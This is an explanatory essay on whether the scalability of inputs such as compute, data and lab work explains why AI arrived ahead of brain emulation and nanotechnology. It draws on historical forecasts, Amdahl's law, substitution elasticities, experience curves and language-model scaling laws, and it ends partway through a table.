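# Scalability of inputs as a predictor of which transformative technology arrives first

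## What is the claim, and which order did earlier forecasters expect?

A transformative technology is one whose effect on society would be comparable to that of the industrial revolution. From the 1980s onwards, a small circle of engineers, philosophers and economists debated which would come next. The main candidates were advanced artificial intelligence, whole brain emulation and atomically precise manufacturing, with advanced biotechnology a less central one. AI has since pulled far ahead. One explanation is based on inputs, meaning anything that progress on a technology uses up, such as compute (computing power), data, experiments, instruments or skilled labour. According to this explanation, AI leads because its developers can buy most of the inputs they need in bulk and use them in parallel, while the other fields are limited by laboratory work, brain scanning or the control of single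 atoms.

### The candidates

In this debate, artificial intelligence means software that can do most human mental work at least as well as people can. *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence* (Eth, 2017) distinguishes "de novo" AI, which programmers build from the ground up, from neuromorphic AI, which uses some of the brain's working principles without copying any particular brain.

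Whole brain emulation is a computer model that reproduces a brain's behaviour by reproducing its internal causal workings. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) distinguishes this from simulation, which only has to match the outward results. The philosopher Nick Bostrom described the usual proposal in a 2014 article for The Conversation. Technicians would preserve a brain, cut it into thin slices and scan them with an array of microscopes. Software would extract the map of neural connections from the images, researchers would add models of how each type of neuron behaves, and a large computer would run the result.

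Atomically precise manufacturing is a proposed way to make large objects using machines that control where each molecular building block bonds. The engineer Eric Drexler made the idea famous in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, where he imagined "replicating assemblers" that could build all sorts of things, including copies of themselves. He and his readers also called the technology molecular manufacturing or nanotechnology.

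Advanced biotechnology covers the redesign of genomes, cells and organisms, from engineered pathogens to the genetic enhancement of human intelligence. Unlike the other three, it already largely existed. The inventor Ray Kurzweil wrote in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) that biotechnology had reached its critical stage by then.

The order mattered to these writers because whichever technology came first would change the conditions under which the others arrived. Bostrom considered emulation and AI in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which the reading-group notes *Superintelligence 27* summarise. If emulations came first, a transition to AI might still follow. Fast, numerous and possibly smarter-than-human emulations might handle it better than people would, but humanity would then have two dangerous transitions to survive. Work on emulation might also accidentally produce neuromorphic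 AI, which Bostrom thought a bad outcome. Eth weighed the same considerations and favoured emulation first. In his article for The Conversation, Bostrom found it even more attractive to enhance human cognition biologically before building any machine superintelligence.

### Three dates of arrival

The "arrival" of a technology can mean when it is first demonstrated, when it becomes affordable to use, or when it transforms society. These dates can be decades apart. Gene-splicing, for example, dates from the 1970s, and few people would say it has yet had the effect of an industrial revolution.

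*When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) estimated that matching human performance would take about 100 million MIPS (million instructions per second). The largest supercomputers of 1998 were within a factor of a hundred of that, and the roboticist Hans Moravec expected their successors to pass it in about ten years. He still put human-like machines in the 2020s, when he expected a machine "brain" to cost about $1,000, because he reasoned that nobody would tie up a twenty-million-dollar computer to imitate one person when millions of real people were available. But he also expected large computers to do the training once and then pass the finished program to myriads of cheaper machines. In that case, an expensive computer can pay for itself long before a $1,000 machine catches up with it, which is a reason to doubt his argument for the later date.

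Kurzweil's two best-known dates also belong to different thresholds and are about sixteen years apart, so neither alone is "the" Kurzweil forecast for AI. He expected a machine to pass a Turing test, in which it has to be indistinguishable from a person in conversation, by 2029, and the "singularity", a rupture in human affairs, around 2045. According to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, the later date comes largely from extrapolating hardware and guessing how much machine computation it would take to disrupt society on a large scale. Losey's *Ray Kurzweil's New Book* (2024) reports that Kurzweil kept both dates in his 2024 sequel.

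### What makes an input scalable

An input is scalable if its supply can grow fast at a steady or falling price and if people can get useful results from using more of it in parallel. Five properties determine how scalable an input is. Compute is the best-documented example because forecasters in the 1990s wrote so much about it.

1. Price. The cost of a unit should hold steady or fall as purchases grow. By Moravec's figures, the amount of computation available at a given cost rose a millionfold between 1940 and 1980.

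2. Speed of supply growth. A cheap input can still be slow to expand. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, pointed out that a government supercomputer performing 3 trillion operations a second cost $94 million, so that even massive extra funding would bring only a modest short-term gain. Better chips had to supply the rest, and they did so quickly. In a postscript of October 1998 he could report an order for a machine more than three times as powerful at $85 million.

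3. Parallel use. A thousand units must do far more than one unit does. In 1992 Moravec tried to fit a robot-mapping program onto a Connection Machine, a computer with 4,096 small processors. Delays in communication between the processors held him to about 40 MIPS, twice the speed of the workstation on his desk. The processors were there, but for his problem most of them were useless.

4. Length of the trial cycle. This is the time one attempt takes before the next can profit from it. Moravec noted that the time needed to bring a new generation of computers to market had shrunk from two years to less than nine months during the 1980s and 1990s. Kurzweil, by contrast, put the delay for American approval of new health technologies at five to ten years. Where no amount of money or equipment shortens such a wait, it is a serial bottleneck.

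5. Demand from other industries. Somebody else should be paying for the input to improve. Bostrom put worldwide research and development on microchips at $20 to $30 billion a year. AI researchers contributed next to nothing to that sum. According to Moravec, their field could not have bought and maintained a serious supercomputer even by pooling decades of its hardware budgets. Only after 1990 did its programs get faster every year, and by then they ran on cheap machines built for a much larger market.

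These properties come in degrees, and some can be present without the others. The Connection Machine had thousands of processors but failed on the third property. A hospital scanner might do well on outside demand but badly on the trial cycle. Most technologies also need several inputs, and having plenty of a scalable one does not help much if another necessary input cannot be increased. An emulation would run on the same kinds of computer as an AI, but its arrival date depends on the least scalable input it needs.

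### A weak claim and a strong one

The weak form of the claim is that AI leads its old rivals because its inputs scaled and theirs did not. The strong form predicts that, among technologies that are physically possible and that people want, those with more scalable inputs will tend to arrive earlier, so someone could predict the order by measuring the inputs today.

The weak form can be true while the strong form is false. AI differs from brain scanning in many ways, and once the leader is known, it is easy to pick out a difference that seems to explain the lead. Money, fashion, regulation or luck might have produced the same lead. Even if scalable inputs did put AI ahead, other factors might decide which technology arrives first in other cases. A fair test of the strong form therefore needs more than one contest, with inputs that a forecaster scored before the result was known. It also needs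 a fixed threshold of arrival, since otherwise a forecaster could rescue a failed prediction by switching from "first demonstration" to "affordable use".

The old forecasts are useful here because the forecasters did not know how things would turn out. Few of them ranked all the candidates, and several who are said to have done so only described a route or stated a preference.

### Nanotechnology before AI

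The firmest ordering came from two nanotechnology researchers, Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, who concluded that basic self-replicating machines would probably be possible "long before an AI can be built". In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004), they compared how much information processing each would need. They put human-equivalent computing at roughly 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ operations a second, whereas an artificial red blood cell might need only about a thousand, and even a robot that repaired living cells should need no more than a billion. They found a similar gap in memory. Known replicators, whether mechanical, biological or software, can be described in at most 10² to 10¹² bits, compared with 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ for a human brain at one bit per synapse. They also argued from evolution that the first replicators may have appeared about 0.8 billion years after the Earth formed, while human-level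 intelligence took more than three billion years longer.

So far the opposite has happened, perhaps because the inputs were not equally easy to obtain. The comparison measured how much computing the finished machine would need, but computing was the one input in the comparison that anybody could buy, and its price was falling every year. The replicator needed very little computing, but it needed parts placed with molecular precision, which nobody sold. The evolutionary argument has the same gap, since evolution began with molecular chemistry and produced brains much later, while engineers began with computers.

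Kurzweil expected a similar sequence, though he presented it as an order of dangers. Humanity would first have to get past designer pathogens, then self-replicating nanotechnology, and would then meet robots whose intelligence rivalled and eventually exceeded its own. He thought humanity would need working defences against nanotechnology by the late 2010s, about ten years before his date for the Turing test. He regarded nanotechnology as "simply the inevitable end result of the persistent trend toward miniaturization", which assumes that progress in shrinking the features on a chip carries over to machines that place molecules. His case for AI also rested on exponential growth, and in a question-and-answer page for the book he predicted that machine intelligence would match human intelligence within a quarter of a century. His extrapolation has proved much more accurate for AI, where the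 falling price was that of computing power, which the technology needed.

The order Drexler expected is harder to determine. In *My Critique Of Drexler*, the economist Robin Hanson quoted later passages in which Drexler described progress as surprisingly fast, "with no barriers in sight", and foresaw a change as profound as the industrial revolution running at the speed of the internet. Hanson objected that much of this analysis assumed the technology would arrive rather suddenly, and perhaps soon, when steady growth was also possible. The passages concern how fast society would change once the technology existed, and do not rank it against AI. To explain the slow progress that followed, Drexler wrote in a preface to a later edition of his book that the public had misread it, and that molecular manufacturing then became a taboo subject in the United States for a decade. If he is right, part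 of the field's delay had a political cause, so not all of it is evidence about inputs.

### Emulation as the route with a map

Emulation appealed to forecasters for a different reason: they could list what was missing. Sandberg and Bostrom wrote that it had a well-defined goal and seemed reachable by extrapolating existing technology. For AI, they said, "we do not have any clear metric of how far we are from success". This view rested on the hypothesis that an emulator's builders would not need to understand the brain as a whole. They would need a database of its low-level parts and the local rules by which those parts change state. Even after the emulation was running, they might not understand how the parts produce intelligence.

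Bostrom repeated in The Conversation that emulation would need very sophisticated technologies "but no new deep theoretical breakthrough". According to the summary in *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, Chapter 2 of his book divided emulation into scanning, translating the scans into a model, and simulating the model on sufficient hardware. All three steps looked attainable through incremental progress by very roughly mid-century.

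None of this is a forecast that emulation would arrive first. Sandberg and Bostrom called their roadmap a first draft and stressed that much of it was speculative. In the article, Bostrom said that several paths should eventually succeed and that we do not know which will be first. He also said emulation might not be first because work on it would probably lead to neuromorphic AI before it produced even a crude emulation. The route that is easiest to describe can still be slow, because a complete list of the remaining steps does not establish how long any of them will take.

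Hanson is the author most associated with emulation arriving first, because his book *The Age of Em* (2016) describes an economy in which emulated workers do nearly all the work. Eth observed that this scenario implicitly assumes emulation arrives long before AI otherwise would have. Emulations have to become cheaper than human labour in most jobs, and the economy has to settle into something like equilibrium, before anyone builds AI by another route, even with emulations working on the problem. A reader can learn a good deal from the scenario without accepting this assumption as a forecast.

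AI specialists seem to have been much less confident in emulation, judging by a survey by Bostrom and Vincent Müller. They asked respondents which research approaches might contribute most to human-level machine intelligence, allowing more than one choice. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* reports that 46% of participants in conferences on artificial general intelligence chose whole brain emulation. Among the hundred most-cited authors in AI, the figure was 0%. The question was about contribution, not dates, so this is weak evidence on order, but it shows that confidence in emulation was concentrated in one community.

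### AI at the pace of the computer

Moravec looked at how much computing power AI researchers had, rather than which ideas they lacked, and argued that AI's performance had followed it. He used the retina to estimate how much computing power would match the brain. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions to detect one edge or one movement. The retina makes about a million such detections ten times a second, so matching it would take a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gave him an estimate of 100 million MIPS for the whole brain.

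He also used this to explain AI's poor record. General computer power grew 100,000-fold between 1960 and 1990, but shrinking budgets pushed AI researchers onto ever cheaper machines, so the power available to a typical AI program stayed at about 1 MIPS throughout. After 1990 it doubled yearly, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998, and machines began to read text, recognise speech and steer vehicles across the country. Computer chess had never stalled in the same way because the game's prestige had always attracted donated supercomputers.

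Hanson replied within weeks, raising what is still the main difficulty. He argued that progress had tracked computing power in areas that many AI researchers had avoided because those areas looked limited by computing power. These researchers had instead chosen problems they believed were limited by how much a program knew about the world. If they were right, there was no particular reason to expect faster computers to help. Moravec answered that the founders of AI had made "a giant mistake" in trying to skim intelligence off the conscious surface of thought. He held that most of it is unconscious and needs trillions of operations a second as well as terabytes of accumulated knowledge. Moravec thus conceded part of Hanson's point, because knowledge is a second input and Moravec's essay had no curve for its supply.

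Bostrom made the compute argument with more attention to software. His upper estimate for the brain multiplied 10¹¹ neurons by 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals a second and 5 bits a signal, to reach about 10¹⁷ operations a second. He took his lower estimate, 10¹⁴, from Moravec. If trends continued, the best supercomputers would pass the lower figure between 2004 and 2008 and the upper one between 2015 and 2024. AI researchers would get access to comparable machines up to ten years later. He expected parallel machines to suit the task because brain-like computation is highly parallel, and he expected funding to continue because each improvement in AI would be profitable. For the software he relied on neuroscience, which he thought might reveal the brain's learning rules and initial structure by about 2012, a date he called "a wild guess". He did not offer the paper as a firm prediction, and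 in a 2008 postscript he put the chance of superintelligence by 2033 at less than 50%.

The paper's lower estimate assumes efficient programs that imitate clusters of about a thousand neurons, and the upper one assumes a model of every neuron separately. On computing power alone, AI loosely inspired by the brain would therefore be possible ten years or more before neuron-by-neuron emulation. Bostrom did not present this as a ranking, and he thought that optimisation would lower the upper figure somewhat. He also judged that backpropagation, the standard method of training artificial neural networks, worked for networks of up to a few thousand neurons but "doesn't scale well". Developers train today's large models with backpropagation. He picked the right input but was wrong about which method would use it, which gives some support for forecasting from inputs but shows that a forecaster can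 identify the input without knowing the mechanism.

### Theory or hardware

A forecaster who focuses on missing ideas would consider emulation the safer bet, because it needs no deep new ideas, while AI might need one more insight or fifty. One who focuses on computing power can project AI progress from the growth of that power, and expects researchers to find the missing ideas once they have enough of it to run the experiments.

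Bostrom saw how the second view could defeat the first. In his article for The Conversation, he wrote that massive amounts of hardware could, to a certain extent, substitute for deep mathematical insight. He disliked this prospect because people could then build a mind they did not understand. But if the substitution works, the obstacle posed by lacking a theory of intelligence can be measured by the cost of the extra hardware, which falls as chips get cheaper. More computing power cannot help in the same way at the scanning stage of emulation, because it cannot recover a detail that the microscope failed to record.

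Forecasters disagreed about whether scanning could scale. Sandberg and Bostrom had proposed running many automated microscopes in parallel and filling in the behaviour of neurons from laboratory experiments, so that more money would buy more scanning. Eth was "very doubtful". Electron microscopy destroys the tissue, so it shows structure but not activity. He thought that much of the brain's information processing happens inside cells and synapses, where only nanoscale probes in living brains could observe it, and those probes did not yet exist. If Eth was right, emulation would first require substantial progress in nanotechnology. Bostrom had noted in 2005 that mature nanotechnology could enable uploading, though he did not say that uploading required it.

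Eth's paper comes closest to a comparison of inputs. In his analysis, de novo AI needs hardware and AI research, neuromorphic AI needs hardware and neuroscience, and emulation needs hardware, neuroscience and the probes. Hardware is the only input all three share, so cheap computing alone cannot explain why one route advanced faster than the others. The explanation must depend on how much each route could do with extra hardware and how fast its other inputs could grow. Eth noted that better hardware speeds up AI research by allowing quicker tests of algorithms, and that it also helps neuroscience. But he was studying which order would be safest, and he did not ask which route would have all its inputs first.

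## How do cheap, parallel inputs speed up a technology?

Extra hardware can bring a technology forward by decades or hardly at all, depending on how much of the work can proceed in parallel, whether a plentiful input can replace a scarce one, and how tightly the parts of the design depend on each other. Simple formulas describe each of these factors.

### Serial time

Suppose a project needs S years of steps that must follow one another, plus P years of work that people can divide up. With N equal teams on the divisible part, the time to completion is

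T = S + P/N

Suppose a project would take one team ten years, and nine years of the work can be split evenly among teams but one year must be done in sequence. Nine teams would finish it in two years (1 + 9/9) and ninety teams in 1.1 years. A million teams would still need slightly more than a year.

Dividing the one-team time by T gives the speed-up. If s is the serial share of the original time, then

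speed-up = 1/(s + (1 − s)/N)

As N grows, the second term in the brackets shrinks towards zero and the speed-up approaches 1/s. With a serial share of 10%, ten teams work 5.3 times as fast as one, a hundred teams 9.2 times and a thousand teams 9.9 times, but the speed-up never reaches ten. The formula is called Amdahl's law, after the IBM computer designer Gene Amdahl.

Amdahl (1967) made the argument without an equation, while defending the single fast computer against designs that linked many processors. About 40% of the instructions that computers executed were "housekeeping", such as moving data around, which seemed to be sequential. He thought a specialised machine might halve that share but would almost certainly not cut it to a third. The formula limits the speedup to 5 times if the share is halved and 7.5 times if it is cut to a third, close to his own estimate of five to seven times.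 He concluded that effort spent on parallel processing was wasted unless sequential processing improved by nearly as much.

Twenty years later, Gustafson's *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law* reported that three engineering programs at Sandia National Laboratories, with serial shares of 0.4 to 0.8%, ran 1,016 to 1,021 times as fast on 1,024 processors as on one. Amdahl's formula would allow speedups of only about 110 to 200. The formula assumes a fixed problem size, but people with a bigger computer usually give it a bigger problem, with a finer grid or more time steps, so the parallel part of the work grows with the machine while the serial part stays about the same. If six minutes of an hour-long run on a thousand processors are serial, the machine does about 900 times as much work in that hour as one processor would.

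Which formula applies depends on what has to happen before the technology arrives. If arrival means finishing one fixed job, the time needed for the serial steps sets the earliest possible date. If a larger job gives a better product, additional inputs can keep improving the result.

Running medical trials in parallel speeds up the search among known candidate treatments, but it doesn't shorten the wait for new candidates that depend on earlier results. Suppose each trial takes five years and one candidate in ten works. Testing candidates one at a time would take fifty years on average to find a success, while testing thirty at once gives a 96% chance of at least one success in five years. But if each round of trials has to start from the results of the round before, four rounds take twenty years on any budget.

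Even when work can be divided, doubling the inputs rarely doubles the speed. Amdahl estimated that two processors sharing a memory needed 2.2 times the hardware of one and delivered 1.8 times the performance. Researchers also get in each other's way, for example by trying the same idea. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) represents this "stepping on toes" with an exponent λ on research effort. If λ were 0.5, a hundred times the effort would bring ten times the progress. Such duplication increases the effort needed to go faster but, unlike a serial bottleneck, sets no upper limit on speed.

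The serial share can also change, so a limit calculated from today's serial steps holds only until somebody finds a faster way to do them. Amdahl conceded that computer designers had overcome each earlier obstacle, even though it was hard to foresee how.

### Inputs that cannot replace one another

The time formula treats every team as interchangeable, but most technologies need several kinds of input. Economists measure how well one can make up for a shortage of another with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is the percentage by which users shift the ratio of two inputs when the relative price of those inputs changes by 1%. A standard way to turn this into output is the constant-elasticity production function. With equal weights on two inputs K and L, it is

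Y = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Let K be a cheap input such as compute and L a scarce one such as laboratory work. With an elasticity of 0.5, ρ is −1 and the function simplifies to

Y = 2/(1/K + 1/L)

When K (compute) and L are both 1, output is 1. If L stays at 1, output rises to 1.82 at K = 10 and 1.98 at K = 100. It approaches 2 as K grows without limit, so adding compute alone can at most double output.

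The result is very sensitive to the elasticity, as the same calculation shows for other values of it. In each case, L stays at 1 and output starts at 1.

| Elasticity of substitution | Output with 10 times the K | Output with 100 times the K | Output with unlimited K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.34 | 1.35 | 1.35 |
| 0.5 | 1.82 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 2.9 | 7.5 | 512 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | no limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | no limit |

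Economists call two inputs complements when the elasticity of substitution between them is below one, and substitutes when it is above one. With complements, increasing only one input can in principle raise output only up to a ceiling. But at an elasticity of 0.9 the ceiling is so high that nobody would notice it for a long time, so a forecaster needs to know roughly how far below one the elasticity is.

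Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017) used this function in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* to study how AI could affect the economy. They divided production into many tasks, some done by machines and the rest by people, and assumed an elasticity below one. Output then depends on the "weak links", the essential tasks that are hardest to improve. The same holds when the product is new ideas. As machines multiply, the pace of discovery comes to depend on the number of researchers, because the function is "bounded by its scarcest argument". With an elasticity above one, adding machines would instead be enough to cause explosive growth, without further automation. Heavy investment in machines has not produced such growth, which gives some support to their assumption of an elasticity below one.

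In this model, machines can still ease the bottleneck by taking over some of people's tasks. If the elasticity is 0.5 and machines are unlimited, halving the share of tasks that need people raises the ceiling fourfold, since the same people can concentrate on half as many tasks. Making the machines faster at tasks they already do would add nothing. So cheap compute helps a technology most when it replaces a scarce input, and much less when it only speeds up a step that wasn't a bottleneck.

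*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) treats tasks as strong complements, with an elasticity of 0.3 between them. It bases this figure on studies of capital and labour, which mostly find values between 0.3 and 0.7. The paper also notes that the share of American business income that goes to computers fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0% recently, even though a chip today holds about 50 million times as many transistors as one in the 1970s. This fits the formula. In the example with an elasticity of 0.5, K earns half of all income when K and L are equal, but only 9% when K is ten times as plentiful. The evidence from computers is suggestive at best, because their share of income had risen in the late 1990s and also depends on how many new tasks people give them.

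Weak links can also delay a technology's transformative effect until long after the technology becomes affordable. In a simulation that Jones and Tonetti call very preliminary, automation speeds up growth for at least 75 years, but output in 2040 is only 4% higher than it would have been without the acceleration.

In AI research, estimates of how easily compute can replace researchers can depend heavily on how compute is measured. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, studied how far OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek shifted from staff to compute between 2014 and 2024 as compute became cheaper relative to wages. Measuring compute in raw operations, they estimated an elasticity of 2.58, which makes compute and researchers easy substitutes. When they instead measured it by the number of experiments a company could run at nearly the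 scale of its largest models, the estimate fell to −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that the two inputs cannot replace each other at all. Frontier experiments had become more expensive despite the much lower price of each operation, because the models had grown.

Neither figure is solid. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, and they had to assume that every company always spent a third as much compute on research as on training. That assumption weakens the second estimate in particular, because it fixes the number of frontier experiments in advance. Still, the choice of unit complicates any attempt to score inputs. Experiments produce the knowledge, and an input that looks scalable when measured in operations can look scarce when measured in experiments.

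Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, list human labour, data and several uses of compute as possible bottlenecks in AI research. For an input that acts through a chain of steps, their rule is to multiply the elasticities of the steps. (An elasticity is the percentage by which output rises when one input rises by 1%.) Suppose 1% more compute improved the software for analysing brain images by 0.5%, and a 1% improvement in that software sped up the mapping of a brain by 0.2%. Then 1% more compute would speed up the mapping by only 0.1%. Cheap hardware speeds up some technologies only through a chain like this, and each step with an elasticity below 1 reduces its effect.

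### Attempts and the design of the technology

The calculations so far cover how much work gets done, but not how much the technology improves as a result. Engineers have long described this improvement with the experience curve, or Wright's law, under which a technology's cost falls by a roughly constant fraction with each doubling of cumulative production. The fall is typically 20%, but it varies considerably between technologies. *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (McNerney, Farmer and colleagues, 2009) offers an explanation for this variation.

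They treat a technology as a set of components, each with a cost, and add up the costs to get the cost of the whole. A component can be a part or a step in a process, such as moving a box across a room, which a forklift might do at first and a conveyor belt later. Components affect one another, so changing one means changing the costs of those that depend on it. Improvement then comes from repeated trial and error:

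1. Pick a component at random.
2. Identify all the components that a change to it would affect, including itself.
3. Draw a new cost at random for each component in this cluster.
4. Keep the new versions if the cluster as a whole has become cheaper. Otherwise go back to the old ones.

If a technology has a single component and each attempt to improve it draws a new cost at random between 0 and 1, half of all attempts are an improvement when the current cost is 0.5, but only a tenth are when it is 0.1. A successful attempt halves the cost on average. Each further halving therefore takes about twice as many attempts as the one before, and cost falls in inverse proportion to the number of attempts.

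Now suppose that three components have to change together. All three new costs must be low at once, and the chance of that falls with roughly the cube of the current cost. Halving the cost makes the next improvement about eight times as hard to find. In general, when attempts are numerous, cost is proportional to attempts to the power −α, with

α = 1/(γd*)

Here γ measures how hard it is to find a better version of a single component, and d* is the design complexity, meaning how many parts must change together for the slowest-improving part to get better. If γd* is 1, each doubling of attempts halves the cost. If γd* is 3, each doubling cuts the cost by about 20%, which is typical of real experience curves. The total number of components does not appear in the formula, so a design with many parts can improve quickly as long as each part affects only a few others.

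When some components have more connections than others, one badly connected component can determine how fast the whole technology improves. A component can improve when engineers change it directly or when they change another component that affects it. In the long run, its rate of improvement depends on the route with the smallest cluster. d* is the largest of these smallest cluster sizes across all components.

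Suppose a design has seven components of equal cost and γ is 1. Six of them can improve through clusters of two, and the seventh only through a cluster of four. After enough attempts to make the six a hundred times cheaper, the seventh is only ten times cheaper, and its share of the total cost has risen from a seventh to more than 60%. When the six are ten thousand times cheaper, its share is 94%, and further work on the others would barely lower the total.

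McNerney and colleagues found in simulations that such designs also improve erratically. Successful changes to the worst component are rare but can reduce the cost substantially, so the cost stays flat for long periods and then drops. Forecasters therefore should not read too much into a few flat years. A designer might improve such a technology more by loosening that component's connections to the others than by funding more attempts.

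### From attempts to years

Predicting dates from the number of attempts requires knowing how fast that number grows. If cumulative attempts multiply by g each year, cost falls by a factor of g^α each year. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, credit this point to the economist Devendra Sahal and support it with data on 62 technologies. Cumulative production, the usual stand-in for attempts, grew roughly exponentially in almost every case, which is why costs that fall with experience also tend to fall at a steady rate over time.

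The table gives the number of years a thousandfold fall in cost would take.

| Yearly growth in attempts | α = 1/3 (three parts change together) | α = 1 (parts change separately) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 217 | 72 |
| 1.5 times | 51 | 17 |
| 4 times | 15 | 5 |

The column headings assume that γ is 1. A thousandfold fall requires a billion times as many attempts as people have made so far if α = 1/3, and a thousand times as many if α = 1. If attempts grew by 10% a year, the fall would take more than two centuries with the more connected design and 72 years with a simpler one. If attempts quadrupled every year instead, the more connected design would take 15 years. Over this range, the growth of inputs matters more than the complexity of the design.

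The speedup comes from faster growth in inputs. At α = 1/3, a single doubling of the budget, followed by growth at the old rate, would make the technology at most about 20% cheaper than it would otherwise have been and would not change its yearly rate of improvement. A cheap input whose supply has stopped growing therefore helps much less than its price suggests.

The earlier formulas determine what g can be. If every attempt needs both a simulation and an hour on a rare instrument, and neither can replace the other, attempts grow only as fast as instrument time. If instrument hours grow by 10% a year, attempts do too, even if compute quadruples every year. This is the top row of the table, where the arrival date depends on the least scalable input.

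The speed of progress also depends on whether people can make attempts in parallel. In the single-component version of the model, the cost after a thousand attempts is the lowest of a thousand independent draws, so engineers get the same result whether they make the attempts one after another or all at once. Real engineers learn from each failure before they try again, which makes their attempts more productive than random draws. But they have to wait for results, so the length of the trial cycle limits how fast useful attempts can accumulate.

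### What the model leaves out

It is difficult to estimate α for real technologies. McNerney and colleagues acknowledge that γ is hard to measure separately and that nobody records attempts directly. The measured complexity also depends on whether one describes the design in terms of whole systems or individual parts. Engineers also often redesign the connections between parts, which the model holds fixed.

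Jessika Trancik, one of the model's creators, told MIT News in 2011 that it was most useful for comparing technologies with similar components but different complexity, such as two kinds of solar cell. AI, brain scanning and molecular machinery are very far from meeting that condition. *Artifact interactions retard technological improvement*, a statistical test from 2017, belongs with the evidence on other technologies. *Nature of innovations affecting photovoltaic system costs* (2025) still presents maps of component interactions as one possible basis for forward-looking cost models, but the approach has not become a routine forecasting tool.

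There are also three larger gaps, and they matter more for technologies that do not exist yet.

**Missing ideas.** Trial and error in the model starts from a complete design that already works, though at high cost, and a technology that lacks an essential component has no such design. *Serendipity and strategy in rapid innovation* (2017) treats a product as something people can make only once they have every component, so nine out of ten are not enough. More attempts may turn up the tenth, but an experience curve can't predict when. Aghion and colleagues compare the search for ideas to fishing, and note that better fishermen do not change "what is in the pond". If good ideas are scarce, a technology with cheap inputs will use up the easy ones sooner and then face the same scarcity as any other technology.

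**Physical limits.** Under the power law, cost can keep falling towards zero, but real costs have a minimum. If 10% of a technology's present cost is materials and energy that no redesign can save, its cost can fall at most tenfold, by the same arithmetic as in Amdahl's law. Performance has limits too. Aghion and colleagues contrast computing, whose speed rose about 10¹¹-fold between the Second World War and 2016, with power plants, which have improved only modestly. Carnot's theorem limits how much of a fuel's heat an engine can turn into work, no matter how many engineers try to improve the design.

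Cost in the model falls smoothly, but usefulness may not rise smoothly with it. For example, a 1,000-step process that fails if any step fails will succeed about once in 23,000 runs when each step is 99% reliable, but about nine times in ten when each step is 99.99% reliable. Engineers could steadily improve every step for years while the product remained useless, and then see it become useful quite suddenly.

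Such a threshold also affects how many attempts are made. A technology that is useful while it still works poorly can earn money, which its makers can spend on more attempts. One that is worthless until it is nearly perfect depends on patrons throughout its development, so its g may stay low even if every input it needs is for sale.

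## Which inputs drove AI, and how far can they still grow?

For most of its history, AI brought in far too little revenue to fund its own development. Developers relied on chips whose development video gamers had funded and on text that people had written for one another. By the time developers had to buy inputs in bulk, they could estimate how much a larger purchase would improve their models.

### Chips and text made for other purposes

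A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a chip built to draw video games. Most of the millions of pixels in each frame can be calculated separately, so the chip has many small processors that do the same short calculation at the same time. Gamers bought millions of these chips, and their money paid for each new generation. Training a neural network consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, which programmers can split up in much the same way, so neural networks suited this hardware very well, unlike Moravec's robot-mapping program. In 2012, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto trained an image-recognition network called AlexNet on two gaming cards in about six days. AlexNet won the field's best-known competition by a wide margin.

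AlexNet needed more than a million pictures that people had labelled by hand. Language models avoid most of this labelling because they learn by predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one), and any text already contains the right answer. The web held an enormous amount of text. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) describes one early public collection of about 9 billion tokens, which included only pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted often enough. By 2025, the makers of public collections were working from scrapes of the whole web and training separate programs to pick out the most useful pages.

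### Training on every position at once

Until 2017, the standard language models were recurrent networks, especially LSTMs (long short-term memory networks). A recurrent network processes a text one token at a time and updates a running summary after each, so it can't start on the thousandth token until it has finished the first 999. Programmers could run many texts in parallel, but not the tokens within each text.

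In 2017, researchers at Google introduced the transformer, in which each position in the text draws directly on all the earlier positions, through a calculation called attention, instead of relying on a running summary. During training the whole text is known, so the program can make its predictions for all positions at once, as long as it hides from each position the tokens that come after it. OpenAI's GPT-3 of 2020, for instance, handled texts of 2,048 tokens in 96 layers. Only the layers had to run in order, so a text took 96 successive steps, where a one-layer recurrent network would have taken 2,048. The transformer needs more arithmetic in total, because it compares every position with every earlier one, but this was worthwhile for anyone with thousands of processors to run in parallel.

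The advantage applies to training. A transformer still writes an answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the previous ones.

### Scaling laws

A scaling law is a measured relationship between an AI model's prediction error and its compute, data and size. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its error, called the loss, is the average negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token that came next. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues found that the loss fell as a power law in model size, data and compute, with some of the trends holding over more than seven orders of magnitude. The network's width and depth had little effect on the loss within a wide range.

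Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and fitted a formula with separate terms for size and data:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited data, since nobody can predict text perfectly. The fitted values were E = 1.69, A = 406, B = 411, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Training takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, and for a given compute budget the loss is lowest at roughly 20 tokens per parameter.

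For a model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion tokens, the formula gives 1.69 + 0.35 + 0.54 = 2.58. The next two rows multiply both size and data by ten, which takes a hundred times the compute.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Operations | Avoidable loss (L − E) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 0.89 | 2.58 |
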